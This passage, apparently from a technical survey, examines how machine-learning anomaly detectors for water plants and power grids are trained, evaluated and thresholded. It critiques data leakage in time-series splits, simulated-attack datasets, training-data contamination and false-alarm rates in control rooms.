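If the correlation between consecutive one-second readings is r = 0.99, a day of readings amounts to 86,400 × 0.01 / 1.99, or about 434 independent values. Reading the sensor ten times a second gives 864,000 values, but r rises to about 0.999, so the result is still about 434. Faster sampling reveals faster events, as with PMUs, but it barely improves the estimate of the sensor's usual level.

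Even 434 may be too high, because the formula doesn't account for cycles. A day of data contains only one morning peak, and a year contains only one winter. Similarly, an hour-long attack fills 3,600 rows of a dataset but is only one example of what an intruder might do.

The distribution also changes with the time of day and the season. *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (2025) compared three years of hourly data from a national grid with a typical synthetic dataset, in which generator outputs are drawn from a uniform distribution. The real data had clear daily and seasonal patterns that the synthetic data lacked. A model trained on the synthetic data would not learn that full solar output at midnight is anomalous.

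Switching a line can change every reading at once. In the three-bus loop of the previous section, bus 1 supplied 0.8, and customers at buses 2 and 3 drew 0.1 and 0.7. The flows were z12 = 0.3, z13 = 0.5 and z23 = 0.2. If the operator opens the line between buses 1 and 3 for repair, the flows become z12 = 0.8, z13 = 0 and z23 = 0.7, although consumption has not changed. The rule z12 + z23 = z13 no longer holds, so a detector that learned it will raise an alarm. Including breaker positions among the inputs helps if the training data contain enough examples of each arrangement.

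Water plants also have operating modes. The water level in a tank may rise by 10 millimetres a minute with the inlet open and fall by 10 with the pump running. Its average rate of change might then be zero, even though the level is rarely steady. Many simple models describe normal operation by one average and one spread, so they would treat a steady level as the most normal state. Engineers can train a separate model for each mode, but each model then has less data to learn from.

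### Splitting a time series without leaking the answer

Researchers measure how well a model works on new data by setting some data aside as a test set. In image classification they commonly choose this set at random, but randomly splitting a time series leaks information between the training and test sets. If 20% of the hours go into the test set at random, 96% of those hours have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the model may score well by remembering neighbouring hours.

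Sliding windows make the leak worse. If each example consists of the present reading and the previous 24, two consecutive examples share 24 of their 25 values. When the model is tested on whether the 3 p.m. reading is genuine, the training example for 4 p.m. may contain the genuine 3 p.m. reading in its history.

The remedy is to train on the earliest part of the record, set the threshold on a later part and test on the last, leaving a gap at each boundary. Each gap should be at least as long as the window plus the time the correlation takes to fade. If readings one second apart have a correlation of 0.99, the correlation falls below 0.01 after 458 seconds, so a gap of eight minutes plus the window is enough for that sensor. Grid loads resemble those at the same hour the day before, so they need a gap of days. If the record is long enough, the engineer can repeat the test, moving all the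 boundaries forward by a month each time.

Data preparation can also leak information from the test data into training. To prevent this, the engineer should use only the training data to calculate averages, scaling factors and imputation formulas, and to choose the input variables. Every second of a given attack should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Shuffling the training examples after the split does no harm.

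When data are split by time, a detector trained on January to June and tested on July to December may do badly either because it is a poor detector or because its training data included no autumn. Splitting by operating condition helps to separate these causes. For example, the engineer can withhold from training all hours with a particular line out of service and report the false-alarm rate for those hours separately. A model that fails on those hours may still be usable if the operator knows to distrust it whenever that line is out of service.

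Random splits are valid for some simulated data. De La Varga and colleagues generated each of their 10,000 samples independently, by varying customer demand at random by 5%, 10% or 20%. The samples have no order, so a random split can't put neighbouring hours in both the training and test sets. For the same reason, the test can't measure how well the method would work during a cold week or a gradual change in demand.

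### Contextual anomalies in three national grids

Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, ran one of the larger comparisons of detectors on transmission grids. They used models of three countries, each with 20 synthetic years of hourly data:

| Grid | Loads | Generators | Plants tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 163 | 36 | 10 hydroelectric |
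| Spain | 908 | 61 | 9 hydroelectric, 1 gas, 2 coal |
| Germany | 560 | 101 | 6 gas, 5 coal |

The researchers falsified the reported output of each of the 33 plants in 10% of the hours. The forged reading showed full output if the plant was running below half its capacity, and zero if it was running above half. Both values are ordinary for a hydroelectric plant, which may start and stop several times a week. Most of these anomalies are therefore contextual, meaning that the reading is wrong only given what the other plants are doing and what the same plant did an hour earlier.

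Seven of the nine algorithms were classifiers trained on labelled examples: naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network and an LSTM. The other two were versions of the small network and the LSTM that predict the plant's output and raise an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. These two were trained only on normal data, although the researchers used the artificial attacks to set the alarm threshold.

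Gillioz and colleagues scored the detectors with F2, which combines misses and false alarms but counts a miss four times as heavily:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

TP is the number of attacks detected, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. Boosted trees and the two neural-network classifiers did best, with similar scores. The LSTM classifier always missed fewer than 5% of attacks, but up to 12% of its alarms were false. The other two missed more attacks, but typically fewer than 5% of their alarms were false. These percentages of false alarms apply when one hour in ten is forged, and a far larger share of alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

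K-nearest neighbours, which gives a reading the label of the most similar training examples, did worst. Forged and genuine hours lie in the same region of the data, so similarity doesn't reliably separate them. The detectors trained only on normal data scored almost as well as the best classifiers. Their typical prediction error was 6–7% of a plant's capacity, which is small compared with a forgery of at least half the capacity.

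A plant's own history mattered more than any other input. Without it, the small network's error on the Swiss plants was around 20% of capacity, and adding the previous hour brought the error below 10%. Longer histories helped only slightly. Adding the loads or the other generators' past output made no difference. Gillioz and colleagues recommend using a day of the plant's own history plus the present output of the other generators. For Switzerland that is 59 inputs, compared with 899 if every generator's history is included.

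They also forged data from up to three other Swiss plants at the same time, to see whether this would mislead the detector about the first. On average this had little effect, because the errors it introduced tended to cancel out. When they chose the most damaging combination, each additional forged plant made large prediction errors about 1.5 times as common.

These are good results, but several features of the experiment make the task easier than it would be in a control room. In *A large synthetic dataset for machine learning applications in power transmission grids*, Gillioz, Dubuis and Jacquod (2024) built the loads from national records, preserving daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, and matched the correlations between loads to confidential Swiss data. An optimisation program then scheduled the generators to keep the lines lightly loaded. To imitate the electricity market, it gave each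 plant a random cost that varies smoothly, with no cycle shorter than eight hours. A neural network may partly be learning patterns produced by this program, and the smooth costs may be one reason why the previous hour is so informative. The mix of plants dates from 2016 and has too little wind and solar.

The test hours were also a random 20% of the record, with the leak described above. It is hard to say how much this raised the scores. The researchers could easily run a cleaner test by withholding a whole group of years, because the 20 synthetic years fall into five groups, and the years within each group share the same nuclear schedules.

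The forged hours also followed genuine readings. A real intruder might falsify the reading all day, and from the second hour the detector's most useful input would be forged too. However, the detectors had no line-flow readings, and an operator with enough flow meters around the plant could catch most of these one-meter forgeries with the residual test. The study shows that learned models can recognise contextual anomalies in a large simulated grid, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in a real one.

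### The public datasets

Most published results for industrial plants come from a few testbeds, which are small working installations built for research. SWaT is the best known. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the SWaT data as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. WADI is a water distribution testbed, and HAI, from South Korea, connects laboratory-scale boiler, turbine and water processes to a simulated power station. The IEEE test grids, by contrast, describe networks and contain no recordings.

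| Dataset | Length | Size | Attacks | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 11 days | 51 variables, read every second | 36 | The normal data begin with the plant starting up |
| WADI | 16 days | 123 or 127 variables, depending on the version | 15 | Very few attacks |
| HAI | About two weeks per release | Roughly 60 to 90 variables | Dozens, depending on the release | Results from different releases aren't comparable |
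| IEEE test grids | No time series | Commonly 14 to 300 buses | None | Each study invents its own loads, noise and attacks |

Copies of the same dataset can differ. SWaT covers eleven days at one reading a second, which is at most 950,400 rows, but the training, validation and test sets in *PhaseNet++* total 1,441,719. That copy must contain repeated rows or data from other recordings. If rows are repeated, the same readings may be in both the training and test sets. Anyone using SWaT should first count the rows and check the time stamps.

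Scores on SWaT are hard to compare for other reasons too. Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-iLSTM*, list published F1 scores from about 0.75 to 0.98. Bommireddy and colleagues point out that some studies score every second while others score whole windows, and that studies also set their thresholds differently. Joshi and colleagues report 0.98 for their own detector, but they replaced the dataset's attack labels with labels derived from rules about how the sensors and pumps should interact, so their score measures how well the detector reproduces those rules, not how many of the 36 attacks it would catch.

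Researchers typically generate readings for the IEEE grids with a simulator such as MATPOWER, which Zhang and colleagues describe as widely used. Two studies of "the 118-bus system" may therefore use the same wiring diagram but completely different readings. The wiring itself may also be atypical. *GridForge* (2026), which builds synthetic grids because access to real ones is restricted, notes that abstract network models differ substantially from real grids in how many lines meet at each bus and how tightly the buses cluster.

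Some real recordings are public. *Real-world energy data of 200 feeders from low-voltage grids with metadata* covers two years in Germany and includes information about each feeder (a line that supplies a group of customers) that helps researchers study drift. A detector developed on a testbed or a simulated grid can't be run directly on this data because the sensors are different. But researchers can retrain the same design on the first year and count its false alarms in the second. None of the datasets in the table is long enough for this test.

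## Training when real attacks are scarce

A classifier needs labelled attacks to learn from, but real ones are so hard to obtain that its designer usually has to invent them. Researchers staged every attack in the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets, for example. The alternative is to train a model on normal operation alone, which any plant can record. This avoids guessing what an intruder will do, but it assumes that the recording contains only normal operation.

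### What the public record contains

Intrusions into industrial systems are common, but most are of little use for training a detector, because reaching a controller doesn't necessarily change the physical process. In July 2026 alone, hackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems and disrupted operations at some of them (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*).

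Some recent attackers did falsify what operators saw. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders who disrupted field controllers and manipulated the data on operators' displays, in a few cases causing financial loss. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a November report from the security company Palo Alto Networks on one such group, which was putting slogans on operators' screens in 2023 and has since begun rewriting control logic and faking displayed values. The best-known older case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while replaying recorded normal readings to the operators.

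Nobody seems to have published a count of incidents that involved forged readings, and "faked values" could mean several things. If the intruder changed only the value on the screen, the historian may still hold the true one, and a detector connected to the controller can spot the difference. If the intruder changed the value at the sensor, every copy is false. If the intruder rewrote the control logic, the readings may be genuine but show a process behaving strangely. A defender needs to know which of these happened before using an incident as a training example, and public summaries rarely give enough detail to tell.

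Sensor records are even harder to get. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports that several state-owned operators classify their controller code as confidential and may not share it even with their own security contractors. These operators were more willing to let contractors passively record a controller's inputs and outputs, but such recordings contain mostly normal data.

Operators can't attack a running plant to collect training data, and testbeds only partly solve the problem. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried out attacks on the SWaT testbed but stopped each one after two to seven minutes, partly to avoid a major fault. They explain that the original SWaT dataset has only 36 attacks because engineers designed each one by hand, which required a thorough understanding of the plant, and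 some of the designs had no effect.

Data from different sites are also hard to combine because, as Wolsing (2026) notes, two industrial control systems are rarely identical. Photographs from many cameras can train one vision model because every photograph is a grid of pixels, but a detector built for a plant with 51 variables can't take readings from a plant with 80 as input. Engineers can reuse the idea of an attack, such as falsifying a tank level, but they have to simulate its effects again for each site.

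### Too many attacks to simulate

Suppose an operator has one flow meter on each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus test grid, and an intruder controls 80 of them. The number of ways to choose those 80 meters is

186! / (80! · 106!) ≈ 10^54

A simulator that had produced a million of these selections every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^30 of them. The forger also has to choose the false values. This grid has 186 readings and 117 unknown angles, which leaves 186 − 117 = 69 independent checks on the readings. Each selection contains 80 readings, more than the number of checks, so it always allows forgeries that leave the DC residual unchanged. These forgeries can vary in at least 80 − 69 = 11 independent ways.

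The figure of 10^54 somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because many selections allow the same forgery and a model doesn't need an example of every attack, just as a vision model doesn't need a photograph of every dog. The practical question is how well a classifier recognises attacks unlike those in its training data.

### Classifiers trained on simulated attacks

The designer can simulate attacks on some of the normal readings and train a classifier on the labelled data. The classifier can identify the type of attack, and it often detects the types it was trained on better than a detector trained only on normal readings. Published detection rates above 99% are common.

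Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested how well three published classifiers (a random forest, a support vector machine and an LSTM variant) detect unfamiliar attacks. They used data from a laboratory gas pipeline, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data and then measured the detection rate on that category.

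The random forest's detection rate fell from 97.8% to 2.2% for commands that changed the controller's parameters, and the LSTM variant's fell from 90.3% to 6.3% for commands that changed the state of a device. Both models still caught nearly all attacks that used malicious function codes (the part of a message that tells a device what to do), but the support vector machine caught only 54.1%. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed in any of these tests, so an operator watching for false alarms would not have noticed the drop in detection.

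The researchers also removed individual attack types from the training data. Three of these attacks replaced the pressure reading with random values. Two used implausible values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10^31, while the third mostly used values within the normal range, such as 7.52. All three classifiers became much worse at detecting the in-range attack when they had no training examples of it. Machine learning matters most for this attack, because a simple limit check would have caught the implausible values in the other two.

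When the training and test attacks come from one generator, a high score shows that the readings contain enough information to separate that generator's attacks from normal operation. But the model may be relying on a by-product of the simulation. For example, if a program adds sensor noise to all readings and then overwrites some of them with exact values, a classifier can score almost perfectly by flagging readings without noise. It would miss a real attacker who adds noise to the forged readings.

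Kus and colleagues argue that drawing the test set at random is unreasonable in security, because attackers keep changing their methods, though it is reasonable in image classification, where new pictures resemble the old ones. A more informative test withholds whole types of attack from training, as theirs did, or uses attacks that a different team generated with different software.

### Models that forecast or reconstruct

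Training a detector only on normal data avoids having to choose which attacks to simulate. The two main designs are models that forecast the next readings and models, such as autoencoders, that reconstruct the current ones. They tend to miss different anomalies. A forecasting model easily detects a sudden jump, but its forecasts can follow a slow forgery because the forged readings soon become its input. A reconstruction model can detect that one sensor contradicts the others even if the contradiction developed slowly, but if its summary of the readings is too detailed, it may reconstruct anomalies as accurately as normal readings.

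Both also treat any change in normal operation as a possible anomaly. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can cause false alarms, using the stored errors of five detectors. They converted the errors to a common score and set a threshold that only 1% of the normal training readings exceeded. In SWaT's test period, four of the detectors then flagged 78–80% of the normal readings, and the fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%.

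Three of those four detectors still scored a randomly chosen attack reading higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 80% of the time, so a better threshold would have helped them considerably. The fourth, a model called TranAD, did so only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Rules and equations learned from normal operation

GeCo belongs to a group of methods that learn explicit rules. The simplest look for statements that are always true in normal data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate industrial detectors, gives the example of a tank whose level is always below the maximum when the inlet valve is open. These methods convert readings into such statements, keep the combinations that always hold in the normal data, and raise an alarm when one is later broken. But a rule can hold throughout a week of data by coincidence.

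Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, fit equations instead. For each sensor, GeCo tries many short formulas that predict its next value from its present value and a few other signals. Least squares sets the coefficients, and the program keeps the formula with the smallest average squared error. For the first tank in SWaT, it found

level_t = 1.0 · level_(t−1) + 0.192 · inflow − 0.197 · outflow + 0.009

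This is the tank balance an engineer would write down. With flows in cubic metres an hour and the level in millimetres, both flow coefficients correspond to a tank area of about 1.4 square metres. The coefficients differ by less than 3%, perhaps because the two flow meters aren't calibrated identically. A hand-written balance would need a correction for this, but the fitted equation already includes it.

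GeCo then adds up the prediction errors that exceed their usual size, much like the running sum in the water-tank detector of Zizzo and colleagues. It raises an alarm when the sum passes the largest value from the training data, multiplied by a safety factor. Each sensor has its own sum, so the operator can see from the alarm where to look. GeCo caught a SWaT attack that falsely raised the level reading by 1 millimetre every second. However, a forgery slow enough to keep the errors within their usual size would never add to the sum.

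Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors, including a rule-mining program called Invariant and a forecasting neural network called Seq2SeqNN. Besides the three testbeds, they used BATADAL, a dataset of hourly readings from a town's water network. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught and the number of separate false alarms.

| Dataset | GeCo | Invariant | Seq2SeqNN |
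|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 86%, 4 false alarms | 86%, 182 | 75%, 36 |
| WADI | 79%, 0 | 43%, 2 | 64%, 7 |
| HAI | 90%, 8 | 50%, 12 | 26%, 14 |
| BATADAL | 100%, 0 | 100%, 865 | 14%, 1 |

GeCo's designers ran this comparison with reproduced versions of the other programs. Invariant's original developers had reported better results for their program, which caught 92% of attacks on SWaT and all of them on WADI. GeCo's designers also chose two of its alarm settings separately for each dataset, which may be difficult at a new plant. With default settings, though, GeCo caught all five attacks in a simulated chemical process without a false alarm. Shi and colleagues' results partly support the ranking, since GeCo separated attacks from normal readings best on SWaT but only moderately well on WADI.

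Fitted equations also save a lot of work. Wolsing and colleagues report that experts from Singapore's public utility spent months trying to write a complete model of SWaT and failed. In their test, a detector based on hand-written rules caught 53% of the SWaT attacks with three false alarms. It probably missed so many because people tend to write rules only for the parts of a plant they consider important, leaving the other parts open to attack.

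The control program is another source of rules. Zhou and colleagues designed SRLR to work out a controller's formulas from its recorded inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes formulas built from basic symbols, SRLR checks how well each one reproduces the recorded commands, and training makes the better proposals more likely. Many controllers switch between operating modes, so SRLR finds a formula for one mode, sets aside the data that formula fits, and repeats this on the rest. It can also search for the formula in terms of frequency instead of time, which turns integrals and derivatives into ordinary algebra.

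An alarm then means the controller issued a command its usual formula doesn't produce. This makes the method suited to attacks that rewrite control logic, as the recent water attacks did. But Zhou and colleagues assume the sensor readings are genuine. If an intruder forges a low tank level and the controller correctly opens the inlet, the command matches the formula and SRLR raises no alarm. The method also doesn't cover controllers whose logic is dozens of conditional branches instead of a compact equation.

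### Physics-informed models and mixtures

A physics-informed model is a neural network whose designer has built known physical laws into its training. One common way is to add a penalty to the loss function:

minimise Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ ‖g(x̂)‖²

Here x̂ is the network's output, and g(x̂) measures how far it violates the laws. For the three-bus loop with equal lines, g would be ẑ12 + ẑ23 − ẑ13. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum of the two errors. A larger λ makes the network follow the physics more closely but fit the recorded readings less closely.

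The penalty helps most when data are scarce, because the network doesn't need examples to learn that flows balance. It can do harm when the law is out of date. For example, after the operator opens a line in the loop, the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer. It also gives no direct protection against a forgery of the form a = Hc, which satisfies the law exactly.

Designers can also combine several detectors, but raising an alarm whenever any one of them does usually works poorly because the false alarms accumulate. In the comparison by Wolsing and colleagues, the other five detectors together caught only five of the attacks that GeCo missed across all four datasets. On SWaT, adding Invariant would have caught two more attacks, but Invariant raised 182 false alarms.

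Using each model for a different task makes more sense. Physical rules can reject impossible readings, a model trained only on normal data can score the rest, and a classifier can suggest a cause after an alarm. The classifier may still suggest the wrong cause if the attack is unfamiliar, but it can't cause the attack to be missed. Similarly, SRLR could monitor commands while another detector checks the sensors.

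### Generating attacks by computer

Researchers have tried to make simulated attacks less dependent on what a few engineers can think of. Umer and colleagues started from the 36 attacks on SWaT. They reduced 15 of the plant's variables to two values each, such as open or closed, and searched the attack data for combinations that often occur together. This produced 835,020 patterns, most of which described normal operation. Removing the 717,060 that matched rules from the normal data left 117,960.

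They then tried 24 randomly chosen patterns on the testbed. Nineteen had a visible effect, such as a rising tank level or an overdose of chemicals, two had none, and three described what the plant was already doing. That is a good success rate for an automatic method, though 24 trials are too few to estimate it precisely.

The 117,960 patterns must overlap heavily, because fifteen two-valued variables have only 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations. The patterns include valves, pumps and flows but no tank levels, and they have no time dimension, so they can't describe a slowly drifting reading. Umer and colleagues didn't train a detector on them. A detector trained on them could not be fairly tested on the original 36 attacks, because the patterns come from those attacks.

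Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, generate attacks and train the detector in the same loop, which they call Evo-Defender:

1. A neural network learns to predict how the plant will respond to a change in its sensors, actuators or settings.
2. A search program proposes attacks and favours those that would push the plant towards its safety limits in ways that earlier attacks did not.
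3. The researchers run the chosen attack on the plant or its simulator.
4. If the detector makes a mistake, they retrain it on the misjudged data together with a small set of older examples, so that it doesn't forget what it learned before.

The loop repeats until the detector performs well enough. Running the attack, instead of editing recorded readings, captures its side effects. In a simulated chemical process, for example, even a modest rise in reactor temperature disturbed other sensors before the temperature reached its own limit.

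On 103 new attacks against that process, the detector caught 89 and raised false alarms in 7 runs. Forecasting models caught all 103 but raised false alarms in 36 to 38 runs, mostly triggered by small sensor drift. On a real robot arm, Evo-Defender caught 38 of 44 attacks with no false alarms, compared with 14 for the best forecasting model. On the chemical process, Evo-Defender needed 68 recorded runs, while the same detector without the special training methods needed 224.

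The new attacks came from the same search program as the training attacks, so these results are open to the objection Kus and colleagues raised. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector might not recognise a truly novel attack. The search seems to produce more varied examples than engineers could write by hand, but attacks designed by someone else would be a better test.

### When the "normal" data contain attacks

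Normal-only training also fails if an attack gets into the training data, because the model then learns to treat the attack as normal. This can happen when someone forgets to label an incident or merges two historian exports with misaligned time stamps. An intruder may also alter the stored records.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT with three kinds of training-data contamination. Random injection added randomly chosen attack rows to the normal training data (a row holds all the plant's readings for one second). Similarity-targeted injection added the attack rows closest to the average normal row. Feature noise added small random errors to some existing normal rows. The number of added or altered rows was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of rows in the clean training data.

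The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is the detector's lowest score under any contamination, calculated by subtracting its largest drop from its clean score.

| Detector | What makes a row suspicious | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Large error in rebuilding 30 seconds of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
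| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Fewer training rows nearby than its neighbours have | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Its nearest neighbours all lie in similar directions | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Large error in rebuilding one row | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | Far from the fifth-nearest training row | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Outside a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
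| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Doesn't fit the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram method (HBOS) | Rare values on individual sensors | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster method (CBLOF) | Far from the large clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Far from the centre of the most typical rows | 0.73 | 0.60 |

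Random injection at only 1% reduced the scores of LOF, ABOD and KNN to between 0.31 and 0.40. An alarm that never switched off would score about 0.22 on these data, so the three detectors became practically useless. The SVM, PCA, the histogram method and the isolation forest held up well, but on clean data they had missed 29–42% of attacks, compared with 14–23% for the five best detectors.

KNN compares a row with only a few others, so a handful of similar attack rows in the training data makes an attack look ordinary. PCA summarises the whole training set, which 1% of the rows usually changes very little. Feature noise had almost no effect on any detector, but the researchers tried only one noise level, 15% of each sensor's normal spread.

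Ten of the 11 detectors used a random split, which probably exaggerates the collapse of the neighbour-based methods. A 1% budget added roughly 2,800 attack seconds, about one for every 20 seconds of attack in the dataset. LOF, ABOD and KNN trained on a random sample of 50,000 rows, which may have reduced this to one for every two minutes of attack. Either way, the training data would contain rows closely resembling most attacks in the test data. A real labelling error would more likely put one whole attack in the training data and leave out the others. A fairer test would do the same and score that attack separately from the rest.

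Random splitting also spreads the normal rows from the attack period across the training and test sets. This hides the shift in normal behaviour that Shi and colleagues found between SWaT's training and test periods. The LSTM autoencoder's data stayed in time order, but its contaminated rows were drawn at random from all the attacks and may have included some seconds from its test set. Its scores are also for 30-second windows instead of single rows, so its position in the table is only a rough guide.

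Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold with clean, labelled attack data, which a plant without attack records wouldn't have. They also tuned some detectors more than others and didn't test contamination that an intruder had designed for a particular model. PCA and the SVM are still sensible starting points when an operator can't be sure that the training data are clean. Both trained in under 20 seconds, so the operator can easily retrain them without a suspicious week of data and compare the alarms.

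Regular updating can also let attack data into a detector's description of normal. Shi and colleagues tested a scheme on five detectors and three datasets that recalculated the description of normal errors every hour from a recent 12-hour window, pausing when there were many alarms. The update improved the separation between attack and normal readings in four of the seven cases where normal errors had clearly grown since training. It worsened the separation in all eight cases where the original description still fitted. For GeCo on SWaT, the chance that an attack reading scored higher than a normal one fell from 89% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from random scoring.

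## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring performance

A detector trained on normal data scores each set of readings, and an engineer has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. This trade-off is often hard to see in published results, because researchers choose the threshold using labelled attacks that a working plant doesn't have, or report a measure that doesn't reflect the burden of false alarms.

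### Choosing a threshold from normal data

The usual method needs no attacks. The engineer runs the trained detector on normal readings that it has not seen before and picks the threshold τ so that

(number of normal scores above τ) / (number of normal scores) = α

where α is the false-alarm rate the plant is willing to accept. Bommireddy and colleagues set α to 1%, which puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the normal scores. Other researchers use the highest normal score, but then a single odd reading can determine the threshold.

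A percentile estimate is less reliable when few scores lie above it. Bommireddy and colleagues set their threshold using 1,387 normal windows, so about 14 scores, or 1%, lay above it. Even if the windows were independent, a count of 14 has a random error of about √14, or 27%, so the real false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

Setting a stricter threshold takes much more data. The one-second readings in the earlier example amounted to about 434 independent values a day. If the scores are as strongly correlated as those readings, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces about one independent false alarm every 23 days, so a year of normal data contains only about 16 from which to set the threshold.

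The false-alarm rate may also change once the detector is in use. Shi and colleagues tested this on the HAI testbed with GDN, a neural network that forecasts each sensor from related ones. They set each threshold to flag 0.5% of the normal readings in the development data. On the test data, a score combining the errors of all sensors flagged 2.19% of normal readings and 72.1% of attack readings, while a score based on the largest single error flagged 0.51% and 38.4%. The combined score separated attacks from normal operation better, but its false-alarm rate was over four times the expected 0.5%. The threshold is therefore worth checking on a later stretch of normal data before the detector is connected to an alarm.

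### What a false-alarm rate means in a control room

A detector that scores readings every second produces 86,400 scores a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 864 wrongly flagged readings a day, or an average of six every ten minutes.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console and rates anything above two as poor. The target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes on average to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. It covers every alarm in the plant, and many control rooms are already at or above it. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

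Too many alarms are dangerous because operators get used to ignoring them. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in 1994. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. An alarm that means only "something is unusual" doesn't meet this standard unless the plant has decided what the operator should do next.

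The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector produces a score. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used readings 30 seconds apart, which gives 2,880 scores a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% then means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. Blakely chose the 0.1% limit before seeing any results and then reported how much each detector caught within it. An operator can use these results directly because they show how much a detector catches at a known false-alarm rate.

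### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common attacks are. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of readings that belong to attacks, then

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The benchmark column uses the share of attack samples in Ozbek and colleagues' version of the SWaT data, which is 12.14% (54,621 of 449,919). The other column assumes a plant that takes readings every second and is under attack for one hour in a year.

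| | Benchmark, per 100,000 readings | Plant, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 12,140 | 3,600 |
| Attack readings flagged | 11,533 | 3,420 |
| Normal readings flagged | 879 | 315,324 |
| Precision | 93% | 1.1% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of an alarm that never goes off | 87.9% | 99.99% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but about 93% of its alarms are right on the benchmark and only 1% are right in the plant. To make half of the plant's alarms right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.011%, or nine flagged readings a day. As calculated above, a plant would struggle to collect enough normal data to set a threshold reliably for that rate.

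Accuracy, the share of all readings that the detector labels correctly, is misleading here. In the plant, an alarm that never goes off has higher accuracy than a detector that catches 95% of the attack.

F1 is better because it doesn't count the huge number of normal readings that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. But rarer attacks alone lower it from 0.94 to 0.02, so F1 scores from different test sets are comparable only if the sets contain similar shares of attacks. In the test set of Bommireddy and colleagues, for example, 21% of the windows contain attacks. F1 also gives detecting the first second of an attack the same weight as detecting the last, although a warning in the last second may be useless.

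Researchers rarely test detectors the way a plant would use them. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reviews and comparisons of industrial datasets. None reported testing on streaming data, and fewer than half rigorously separated training and test data.

### From flagged readings to events

Most systems group flagged seconds into events so that the operator gets one alarm per event. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) merges flags that are no more than 6 to 10 time steps apart and drops any event shorter than 5 to 8 steps. Suppose the allowed gap is 10 seconds and the minimum length is 5 seconds. If a detector flags seconds 100–104, 109–112 and 300, the operator gets one alarm for seconds 100–112 and none for second 300.

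Waiting for five flags delays the alarm by at least four time steps. This delay is negligible with one-second data, but it is at least four hours with hourly readings such as BATADAL's.

*Detect First, Explain Later* counts an attack as detected if any event overlaps it, and an event as a false alarm if it overlaps no attack. This is closer to what operators experience than a score for each second, and it stops long attacks from dominating the results. The longest attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours and makes up about 70% of the attack readings that Shi and colleagues scored. A detector that caught only this attack would detect about 70% of those readings but miss nearly all the attacks.

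Averages over readings can hide failures in other ways too. On HAI, Shi and colleagues found that a randomly chosen attack reading had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. When they calculated this separately for each of 50 attack intervals, the chance ranged from 25% to almost 100%.

Event scores can also be misleading, because an alarm that never switches off forms one long event that overlaps every attack. It therefore detects 100% of attacks with no false-alarm events. Anyone reporting event scores should also report the share of normal time that the detector spends in alarm.

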